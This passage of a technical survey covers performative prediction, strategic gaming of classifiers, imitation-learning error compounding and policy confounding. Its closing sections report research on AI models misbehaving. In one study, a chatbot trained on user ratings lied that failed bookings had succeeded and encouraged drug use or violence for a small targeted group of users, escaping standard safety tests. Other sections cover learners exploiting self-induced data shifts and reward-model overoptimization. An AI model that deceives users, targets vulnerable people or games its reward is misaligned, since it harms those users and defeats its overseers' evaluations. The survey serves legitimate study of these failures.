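Hiding a cutoff can make a lender's decisions more or less accurate. If applicants don't know that the lender uses a score, they don't try to change it, and a cutoff of 0.5 produces no errors. Publishing that cutoff when people can game the score leads to 20% errors. But if the lender has already raised its cutoff to 0.7 and applicants still believe it is 0.5, those between 0.5 and 0.7 don't try to raise their scores, and the lender wrongly rejects them all. Publishing the cutoff would then remove the 20% error. Podimata reports that Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues studied the difference in error between hidden and published rules, which they call the price of opacity, and found that it can be positive or negative.

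The Kenyan participants did not guess secret rules well. The standard rule for recognising high earners rewarded more outgoing calls and fewer outgoing texts. Participants who knew only that they should act like a high earner made about 7 fewer calls and sent about 14 more texts a week. Those who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts. The standard errors are about 9 to 16, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero. However, a model that assumes everyone knows the rule would not have predicted the changes among participants who did not know it.

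People can also learn the rule gradually from friends, rejections or partial explanations. According to Podimata, researchers have proposed several models of this, but none has become standard. Lee Cohen and colleagues, for example, study how a decision-maker could release information about a classifier to help qualified people pass without helping others game it.

### When people do not choose the best response

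Suppose only 30% of the lender's applicants respond to the rule. With the cutoff at 0.7, the lender rejects the 70% of good borrowers between 0.5 and 0.7 who don't respond, which is 14% of all applicants. With the cutoff at 0.5, it wrongly accepts only the 30% of applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 who do respond, which is 6% of all applicants. Adjusting for gaming therefore more than doubles the error. The higher cutoff is better when more than half of the applicants respond.

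Podimata describes work by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues showing that standard strategic classifiers can break down when people depart slightly from the best response. The researchers propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly inaccurate version of the rule, so people spread out instead of all landing exactly on the cutoff. Raman Ebrahimi and colleagues study people who misjudge how much each feature matters and so may change too much or too little.

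Yiling Chen and colleagues make the weaker assumption that nobody moves further than a known distance. If that distance is 0.2 and people only raise their scores, an applicant who reports 0.7 or more must have started at 0.5 or above, and one who reports less than 0.5 must have started below 0.5. The lender can be sure of this without knowing how applicants made their choices, and is unsure only about those who report scores in between.

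## Predictions that change what they predict

Applicants who respond to a lender's cutoff are trying to get a loan, but a prediction can also change its target when nobody is trying to influence it. Suppose a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges him a higher interest rate to cover the risk. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps cause the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" carries out an action instead of describing one.

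### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model, one of which predicts whether patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from patients with a high predicted risk, the prediction can cause the deaths. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 95%, but only 60 would die with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment and all 100 die, the predicted risk will look slightly too low in the records, and retraining would raise it.

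The second kind predicts whether patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. Suppose 40% of one group would return, but home visits cut this to 15%. The records make the model's prediction of 40% look far too high, although it was right about what would have happened without the visits. If the hospital retrains the model on these records and visits only patients with a predicted risk above 25%, the visits stop and the rate goes back to 40%.

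Social scientists studied such forecasts long before machine learning. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases like a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, who was writing about election polls, showed that even when the public reacts to a published forecast, a correct forecast exists if the reaction changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote without a poll, and loses half a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 55% would be wrong, because she would get 52.5%, but a forecast of 53.3% would come true. When the reaction jumps, there may be no correct forecast. In the readmission example, any forecast above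 25% leads to a rate of 15%, and any other forecast leads to a rate of 40%.

### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues represent all such reactions with a *distribution map*, a function D(θ) that gives the distribution of the data once a model with parameters θ is in use. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

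Z is a single case, usually some features and an outcome, and ℓ measures error, for example as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed, so θ affects only the loss, but here θ also determines the data.

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is scored on the data that it produces itself. A deployed model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the deployed model produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model again.

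In a mechanised graph, the distribution map adds an edge from the predictor's mechanism variable to M_X, M_Y or both. Retraining adds an edge in the other direction, which completes a loop.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The feature X is 1 or −1, the model predicts that Y = 1 with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is

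P(Y=1|X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

The parameter μ is the effect of X without any model, and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Let both be 0.2. For example, suppose Y = 1 if a student graduates, half of the students come from a rich district (X = 1) and half from a poor one (X = −1), and teachers spend more time on students they expect to succeed. Without a model, 70% of students from the rich district graduate and 30% of those from the poor one.

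Fitting a model to these records gives θ = 0.2, with predictions of 70% and 30%. Once the schools use the model, the actual rates become 74% and 26%, because the predictions move each rate another 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 away from 50%. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, and settles at 0.25, where the predictions of 75% and 25% exactly match the actual rates.

But performative risk is lowest at θ = 1/3, not at θ = 0.25. If the true probability is p, the average squared error is p(1−p), which no prediction can avoid, plus the squared gap between the prediction and p. For this coin the total is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

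| Model | Prediction for X = 1 | Actual rate for X = 1 | Unavoidable error | Error from wrong predictions | Performative risk | Error on the original records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit, θ = 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 | 0.2100 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 | 0.2278 |

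Testing on the original records ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order. The proportions of rich and poor students never change, so every weight would be 1 and reweighting would not help. All three models also have lower error in use than on the original records, so a link between mechanisms does not always raise a model's error.

### Accuracy gained by changing people's outcomes

The optimal model makes wrong predictions for both districts. It predicts that 83.3% of students from the rich district and 16.7% of those from the poor one will graduate, when the actual rates are 76.7% and 23.3%. It still has the lowest loss because its exaggerated predictions push graduation rates closer to 0 and 1, where outcomes are easier to predict. The graduation rate in the poor district falls from 30% without a model to 25% with the stable model and 23.3% with the optimal one, yet a developer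 who looked only at the loss would count each step as progress.

The same problem arises when predictions help people. Suppose students with low predictions get extra teaching, so that ε is −0.2. The stable model is then θ = 0.167, and 33.3% of students from the poor district graduate. The optimal model is θ = 0.143, which understates the difference between the districts, so fewer students get help and the poor district's graduation rate is 32.9%. Setting θ to 0.5 would raise the rate to 40%, but the model would predict that no students from the poor district will graduate. Its loss would be 0.40, compared with 0.25 for predicting 50% for everyone.

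Somebody therefore has to decide whether the model should be accurate or should improve outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak describe the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's distinction between two positions. On the "appraisal" view, people should judge a model's influence by its effects, which can be good. On the "mitigation" view, modellers should anticipate the influence and correct for it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first lets values shape a model in ways that undermine its credibility, and the second may give up benefits.

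Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues propose that developers of clinical models test whether using a model improves patients' health, as well as whether its predictions are accurate. Testing accuracy alone would miss the harm done by the mortality model, whose predictions would look almost perfect after causing 40 deaths.

### Why retraining can settle

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the distribution map is *ε-sensitive*, the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, and εβ/γ is less than 1. The map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least total of probability times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other. A β-smooth loss has a slope that changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters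 or the data, and a γ-strongly convex loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ everywhere.

To see why, suppose two successive models differ by d. The data they produce then differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, this moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. Retraining on each model's data therefore gives two new models that differ by at most εβ/γ times d. When this ratio is below 1, the changes shrink towards zero as retraining continues.

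For the coin, ε is 0.2 and β and γ are both 2, so the ratio εβ/γ is 0.2. The distance from the stable model falls by a factor of five each time, from 0.05 to 0.01, then 0.002, then 0.0004.

The theory also bounds the distance between the stable and optimal models by 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. If θ stays between 0 and 0.5, so that the coin model's predictions are valid probabilities, L is 1 and the bound is 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.083. A stable model is therefore a reasonable substitute for an optimal one when predictions have little influence on the data.

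A stable model is also easier to recognise than an optimal one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that checking for stability requires only the data the current model produces, whereas confirming optimality requires knowing what data every alternative would produce. But they also cite work on simple distribution maps where the stable and optimal models are far apart and retraining is provably the wrong approach.

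### When retraining does not settle

Suppose an app predicts the delay on a main road, and each extra minute in its forecast sends enough drivers elsewhere to cut the delay by 1.5 minutes. If the forecast is θ minutes, the delay is 20 − 1.5θ. A forecast of 8 minutes comes true. But if the app starts at 9 and always forecasts the latest measured delay, its next forecasts are 6.5, 10.25, 4.6, 13.1 and 0.4 minutes. The ratio εβ/γ is 1.5, so each error is 1.5 times as large as the last.

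Smaller updates solve the problem here. If the app moves its forecast only halfway to the latest delay, the forecast goes from 9 minutes to 7.75, then 8.06, then 7.98. If instead the delay rose by 1.5 minutes for each extra minute of the forecast, for instance because drivers assumed that a busy road must be the best route, errors would keep growing in the same direction, and smaller updates would only slow their growth.

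Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions does not hold. For example, suppose the outcome y is εθ, with ε positive and θ between −1 and 1, and the loss is yθ. For a fixed y, the loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. If θ is 1, y is positive and the best response is −1. That makes y negative and the best response 1 again, so retraining alternates between the two extremes however small ε is.

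A jump in the distribution map can also keep retraining from converging, even when the loss is strongly convex. The hospital that visits patients only if their predicted risk exceeds 25% will alternate between predictions of 40% and 15% as long as it keeps retraining on the latest records. Such jumps occur wherever an institution compares a prediction with a cutoff.

### Stability without conditions on the map

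Suppose the hospital instead retrains on all its past records, weighting each quarter equally. Its prediction goes from the original 40% to 27.5%, 23.3%, 27.5% and 25%, and the swings around 25% gradually shrink. The hospital ends up making the visits in about 60% of quarters, and the average readmission rate is 25%.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a result like this holds for any distribution map. An algorithm's *regret* is its total loss over a series of rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the rounds continue, even if the data respond to its choices. Their theorem concerns the mixture that picks each of the algorithm's past models with equal probability. On the data this mixture produces, no single model improves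 on the mixture's expected loss by more than the regret per round.

The proof compares the algorithm with an arbitrary fixed model. In each round, the algorithm chooses a model and then receives a new case from the distribution that model produces. The difference between the two models' losses on this case therefore equals, on average, the difference over the whole distribution. Adding up these differences over the rounds gives the regret, plus random deviations that average zero. The argument does not require nearby models to produce similar data.

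For forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome scored by squared error, retraining on all past cases has a regret per round of at most (1 + ln T)/T after T rounds. The bound is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the bound for gradient descent shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T.

The theorem does not provide a single stable model. One may not exist, as in the hospital case, and Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding one is computationally intractable in general when the ratio εβ/γ exceeds 1. A mixture avoids both problems, but it can treat identical people differently. Patients with the same condition would get home visits in some quarters and not in others.

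The theorem does not show that the mixture is good for anyone either. If the hospital visited every patient in this group, 15% would return, compared with 25% under the stable mixture. No fixed prediction would have been more accurate on the hospital's records, so a hospital that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to change anything.

### Effects on features and effects on outcomes

A model can change its data by altering the features, the outcomes or both. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a triage system that causes a covariate shift by changing when and where patients arrive, but not the relationship between symptoms and illnesses. Gaming a credit score changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), as in the lending example.

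In the coin and readmission examples, the features stay the same and the outcomes change. Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo call this *outcome performativity*. They also assume that a person's outcome depends only on their own features and the prediction made about them. The assumption fails for traffic, where a driver's journey time depends on where the app sends other drivers, and for a school with a limited budget, where helping one student leaves less money for the next.

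If the assumption holds, the prediction can be treated as another input. The new mechanism, P(Y | X, prediction), stays the same whichever model is in use, just as the hospital's risk became predictable once its model included the specialist team. Suppose a hospital has 400 high-risk patients, of whom 15% return with a home visit and 40% without, and 600 low-risk patients, of whom 8% return with a visit and 10% without. With these four rates, we can calculate how many patients would return under any model without deploying it. If the model sends visits only to high-risk patients, 120 patients return, and if it sends none, 220 do.

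Learning all four rates is difficult. If the hospital has always used a model that sends visits only to high-risk patients, its records contain no high-risk patients without a visit and no low-risk patients with one. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that data from a single model generally don't cover all four combinations. The hospital would need records from several models, or some randomness in who gets a visit. Leaving some high-risk patients without visits would provide the evidence, but it might harm them.

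Repeated deployments can reveal the distribution map for the coin too. With no model, the rate for X = 1 is 70%, and with θ = 0.2 it is 74%. If the analyst assumes a linear effect, these two rates give ε = 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, and she can calculate the optimal θ of 0.333 without deploying it. The calculation depends on the assumption of linearity, because she has no data for any θ above 0.2.

She also has to wait until people have finished responding. If only a fifth of the effect appears in the first month, the rate for X = 1 is 70.8% at that point, and she estimates ε as 0.04 and the best model as θ = 0.217. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe models of this kind, in which the data depend on their own previous state as well as on the current model. Traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, but borrowers could take years to learn how a new credit model works.

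### How search rankings steer clicks

A search engine ranks results partly by predicting which ones people want, and its ranking also influences what they click on. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour in this way and applies it to an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. That study estimated that an ad gets 0.0048 more clicks per display in the first slot than in the second, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average of 0.0233.

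If two ads were equally attractive, the one in the first slot would collect about 21% more clicks. An algorithm that learned from raw click counts would conclude that this ad was better and keep it in the first slot. The prediction would be self-fulfilling, and more data of the same kind would only make the algorithm more confident. The 21% comes from an observational study, so it depends on the assumption that the researchers separated the effect of position from the quality of the ads.

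Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, avoided that assumption with a randomised experiment on search results. They built a browser extension that rearranges the results a participant sees, imitating an update to the search algorithm, and recorded tens of thousands of clicks. Because the extension picks the arrangement at random, differences in clicks between arrangements reflect position rather than quality. This gives direct evidence of how a ranking affects the clicks that follow it, which is one part of a distribution map.

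*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the European Commission's 2017 case against Google over its shopping-comparison service to show how a measured effect of a result's position on clicks could support such a case. Suppose 80% of a site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. Those visits make up 56% of the site's search traffic. If moving the site down halved its clicks on those occasions, it would lose 28% of its search traffic.

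These are immediate effects on individual users. Website owners have no reason to redesign their pages when one participant sees different results, though they might if Google changed its ranking for everyone. The experiment also does not show what would happen if the search engine repeatedly retrained on the clicks its own rankings produced.

### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

Predictions can also be accurate and have little effect. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools get the results twice a year, with each student marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). The results are meant to help schools decide which students need support, so the state wants a prediction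 of dropout to lead to support that makes it false.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data and found that its predictions were accurate. The system may also have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the analysis could not reliably rule out that it had no benefit. A small effect is consistent with accurate predictions. If schools had used the list to halve the dropout rate among students marked red, the predictions for those students would have looked much too pessimistic, unless the training data already reflected the same help. In the coin example's terms, ε seems to have been small, so the ordinary, stable and optimal models would be nearly the same.

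One explanation is that schools did not have effective ways to help. The researchers argue that even if schools could help effectively, individual predictions would add little to what is already known about each school, because dropout in Wisconsin depends heavily on inequality between schools and districts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in a state as segregated as Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts predict dropout just as reliably.

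Suppose 30 of 100 students drop out of one school and 5 of 100 drop out of another, and risk varies little within each school. If the state can afford to help 100 students, it would select everyone at the first school whether it ranked students by individual risk or compared the schools' averages. A programme that prevents one dropout in five would prevent six either way. Individual predictions would be more useful if the first school had 50 students with a 50% risk and 50 with a 10% risk, because the programme could then prevent five dropouts by helping only the 50 high-risk students. The argument therefore depends on predictable risk varying little within schools, which may not be true in other states.

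Farina and Perdomo cite the Wisconsin study for a different finding, that the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for marking students as at risk. They use this as an example of a discontinuous distribution map. A jump would mean that the label itself helped students near the cutoff, which fits a small increase in graduation rates. But the Wisconsin study could not rule out zero increase, so the evidence of a large effect on individual students is weak.

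### Missing evidence

Very little research on performative prediction uses measured distribution maps. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has measured one by deploying a range of models and recording the data each produced. Such a data set would cover only the deployed models, and researchers could not use it to evaluate a model with a different structure. Collecting it could also be expensive or unethical, since it would mean giving people loans or medical care according to models chosen for an experiment.

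Most experiments instead add an invented reaction to a real data set. In their own simulation, for example, Perdomo and colleagues start with credit records and assume that applicants shift some of their features in proportion to the model's weights, while their chance of default stays the same. Such a simulation can test whether an algorithm converges under the assumed reaction, but not whether real applicants react that way. Kehrenberg and colleagues raise a related objection, that people seldom know a model's parameters and are more likely to respond to its predictions.

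The lack of data matters most for methods that need many rounds of retraining. If borrowers take two years to adjust to a new credit model, ten rounds would take twenty years, and the economy would change in the meantime. These methods are more practical where people respond quickly, as in traffic or online search, or where a good simulation of their responses already exists. Data on outcome performativity are easier to collect because the features stay the same, but Kehrenberg and colleagues report that the data sets from the existing real-world studies are not public.

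Fybish and Susnjak reach similar conclusions after reviewing 84 works. They call for studies that compare the proposed methods in real deployments, and for research on long-term effects, such as whether hiring models entrench inequality. They also found far more work on algorithms than on regulation or human oversight.

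## Agents and models that produce their own training data

A credit model changes its data through the borrowers who react to it. A robot or a game-playing program does so more directly, because each action helps determine its next input. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a special case of this kind of decision problem, in which the environment has no memory, so its response depends only on the current model. Most environments that agents act in do have a memory, so an early mistake can affect the rest of a run.

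### The states a policy visits

A *state* is the situation an agent faces at one step, such as a car's position on the road. For a policy π, let d_π^t be the distribution of states at step t if the agent has followed π until then. The *state distribution* induced by π, written d_π, is the average of these distributions over a run of T steps.

Suppose an expert driver has a 0.1% chance per step of drifting onto the verge, and once there has a 50% chance per step of steering back. In the long run, she spends 0.2% of her time on the verge. A program copies her perfectly on the road but has only a 5% chance per step of getting off the verge, so it spends 2% of its time there. The right way to steer in each state is the same for both drivers. Only the input distribution differs, so this is a covariate shift caused by the policy.

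In a mechanised graph, an edge from the policy's mechanism variable to the states' mechanism variable represents the policy's influence on the states. If other learners use the same road, their policies affect the states too.

To predict the program's error by reweighting the expert's records, an engineer would have to know how often the program will visit each state. When nobody knows the environment's dynamics, the only way to find out is to run the program, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Even with those frequencies, the engineer would have very few of the expert's records from the verge to reweight.

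### How small errors compound

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the outcome to predict. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the error bound for a policy trained this way grows with the square of the task's length.

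Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks the wrong action on an average fraction ε of the steps along the expert's route. Over T steps, the chance that it makes any mistake is at most εT. Until its first mistake, it follows the expert's route and has the same costs as the expert. After that, it may reach states that the expert never visited, and in the worst case it costs 1 more than the expert on every remaining step, for a total of at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT². If the policy always returned to the route immediately after a mistake, the expected extra cost would be at most εT.

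For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the worst case is 10 and the best case is 0.1. The table shows other lengths for the same ε.

| Steps | Back on the route at once | Lost after a mistake, same risk at every step | Lost after a mistake, all the risk at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The last column reaches the bound exactly. Ross and Bagnell gave an example that also reaches it, so no better bound is possible from ε and T alone.

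In many tasks, a mistake does less damage. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with error rate ε on *its own* states has an extra cost of at most uTε over T steps. The proof starts with the expert in control throughout and gives the learner one more step at a time. Each of these T changes adds at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. If u is 5 and ε is 0.001, the bound for 100 steps is 0.5.

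### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Behaviour cloning measures ε on the expert's states, so it doesn't meet that condition. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), trains a first policy on the expert's demonstrations, runs that policy and records the states it reaches. The expert then labels each state with the action she would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the cycle.

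In the driving example, the first policy gets stuck on the verge, so the second one trains on many verge states with the right steering for each. The expert labels every state the learner reaches by the same rule, so P(Y|X) stays the same throughout the data. The guarantee comes from the same kind of no-regret argument that Farina and Perdomo later used for performative prediction. The guarantee is only as good as the best single policy's fit to all the collected states.

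Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of the expert's driving, because the laps were nearly identical and included no recoveries. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 cases each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In a Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, while the policy trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck.

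The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as an input. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. Only a small part of the input in this task depends on the program's own output, so DAgger had less to correct.

### When the square disappears and when it gets worse

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked whether recorded demonstrations could be enough. The εT² bound limits how much worse than the expert a learner with error rate ε can perform, but it doesn't determine how low ε can be.

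Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Analysing whole runs instead of separate steps gives a tighter bound on the extra cost. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learner uses one rule for all steps, the extra cost is at most about T·ln(N)/n, where T is the number of steps, N the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. The older analysis gives T²·ln(N)/n. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, and ignoring constant factors, the new bound is 1.4 and the old one is 138, which is useless because the cost can't exceed 100.

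The result assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. When the expert's choices are partly random, the quadratic growth can return. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task, which fits the theory. They accept that behaviour cloning is probably unstable in some real applications, and think current theory is too coarse to explain why.

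One reason may be that a learner can match a chess move exactly but not a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions the learner's error can grow exponentially, even in an environment that dampens disturbances on its own. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, a deviation of 0.01 millimetres becomes 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

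In the proof, the demonstrations fit two different environments, and the expert's corrections in one would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not copy the expert. The result applies to policies that are smooth and either deterministic or random in the same way in every state. In simulation, a policy that generated its actions with a diffusion model did better than ordinary cloning, and one that committed to several actions at a time did better still. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also prevent the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both committing to several actions at a time and varying the demonstrations.

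### Habits that work only on the usual route

Agents that learn from rewards can also rely too much on their usual states. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal. A signal at the start shows which goal is correct. The agent gets 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step, so it should take the shortest route to the correct goal.

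At first, the agent needs to remember the signal. Once it has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, its location also identifies the correct goal. It can then forget the signal without losing reward, and a neural network may do so. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze that moves the agent from one path to the other. An agent that relies on location alone heads for the wrong goal.

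Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. When the agent moves at random, half of its visits to the upper path follow a green signal, but under the trained policy all of them do. The relation between location and correct goal therefore depends on the policy, although the maze never changes. Reweighting the agent's recent records can't reveal the problem, because in those records the agent never took the lower path after a green signal.

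The experiments compared two standard learning methods, PPO and DQN, with ten runs of each. PPO learns only from data its current policy has just produced, while DQN also learns from stored older experiences.

| Method in the icy maze | Result |
|---|---|
| PPO | Improved at first, then got worse as the agent settled on its route |
| PPO, with 20% of actions replaced by random ones | Did not get worse |
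| DQN, last 100,000 experiences stored | Stayed optimal |
| DQN, last 10,000 experiences stored | Got worse |
| DQN, last 10,000 stored, 10% random exploration | Stayed good |

The larger store helps because it still holds experiences from earlier policies that took other routes. But in a second environment, where the agent has to fetch a key before opening a door, adding random actions wasn't enough to break the habit.

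These are tiny grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is elsewhere. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five earlier studies that reported evidence of it. Some agents in those studies had learned to choose actions from a timer, their own posture or their previous moves, which indicate progress through a task only while the agent behaves as usual.

### Incentives to change the data

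Unlike the maze agent, which gains nothing from creating its misleading correlation, some systems can improve their scores by changing their own inputs. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define *auto-induced distributional shift* as any change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. They investigate when a learning algorithm will exploit such a shift against its designers' wishes.

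In their first test, a program predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number at every step adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the first number's error of 1 from the next step, so the total falls to about 1.25.

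Ordinary training almost never found this trick, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and any move away from 0 increases that error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 has a lower error, so it gets copied. With large populations, the learners often found the trick, although the measure of success had not changed.

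A second test has an agent play the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to maximize only the current reward, so they should never cooperate. Population-based training again led to cooperation. Q-learning, which uses no population, also did so in three of five runs. The Q-learning agent usually repeats its last action, so its data mostly show cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection after defection, with a reward of −0.5. This makes cooperation look better than it is, which is another case of policy confounding.

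Moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step nearly eliminated the problem in both tests, because another learner then receives the benefit of any changes it made. This did not work in a simulated news recommender, where users become more interested in the topics they are shown and leave if they dislike what they see. There, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Krueger and colleagues built those reactions into the simulation, so the result is evidence about the training method, not about real readers.

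### Language models trained on user feedback

Companies can train chatbots on their users' ratings, much as the recommender in the earlier example learned from its users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process several times.

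Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error. It also learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence and rated it well for agreeing.

In a further experiment on these therapy-style conversations, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users such encouragement and behaved properly with everyone else. It could tell them apart because each conversation included information about the user's character. Without such cues, a chatbot would have to treat everyone alike, and it would lose the approval of the other 98% if it encouraged harm. Targeting makes the problem hard to find. If the chatbot misbehaves only with those 2%, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13%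 chance of containing no misbehavior.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users from the original model. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. But in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

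This is good evidence that the training method can find and exploit a small group, but it doesn't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. The simulated users followed instructions that made them exploitable, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead real people about the answers to factual and coding questions.

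### Optimising a learned reward

Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. These responses are the reward model's inputs, so training the language model shifts the inputs away from the responses the reward model was trained on and towards any kind that it overrates.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model to supply the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised language models to score highly on these smaller models.

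In one method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks its favourite. The distance d from the original model is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is about ln n − (n−1)/n. The true reward, compared with the original model's, closely followed this formula:

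R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 and 0.25, the results are:

| Responses to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

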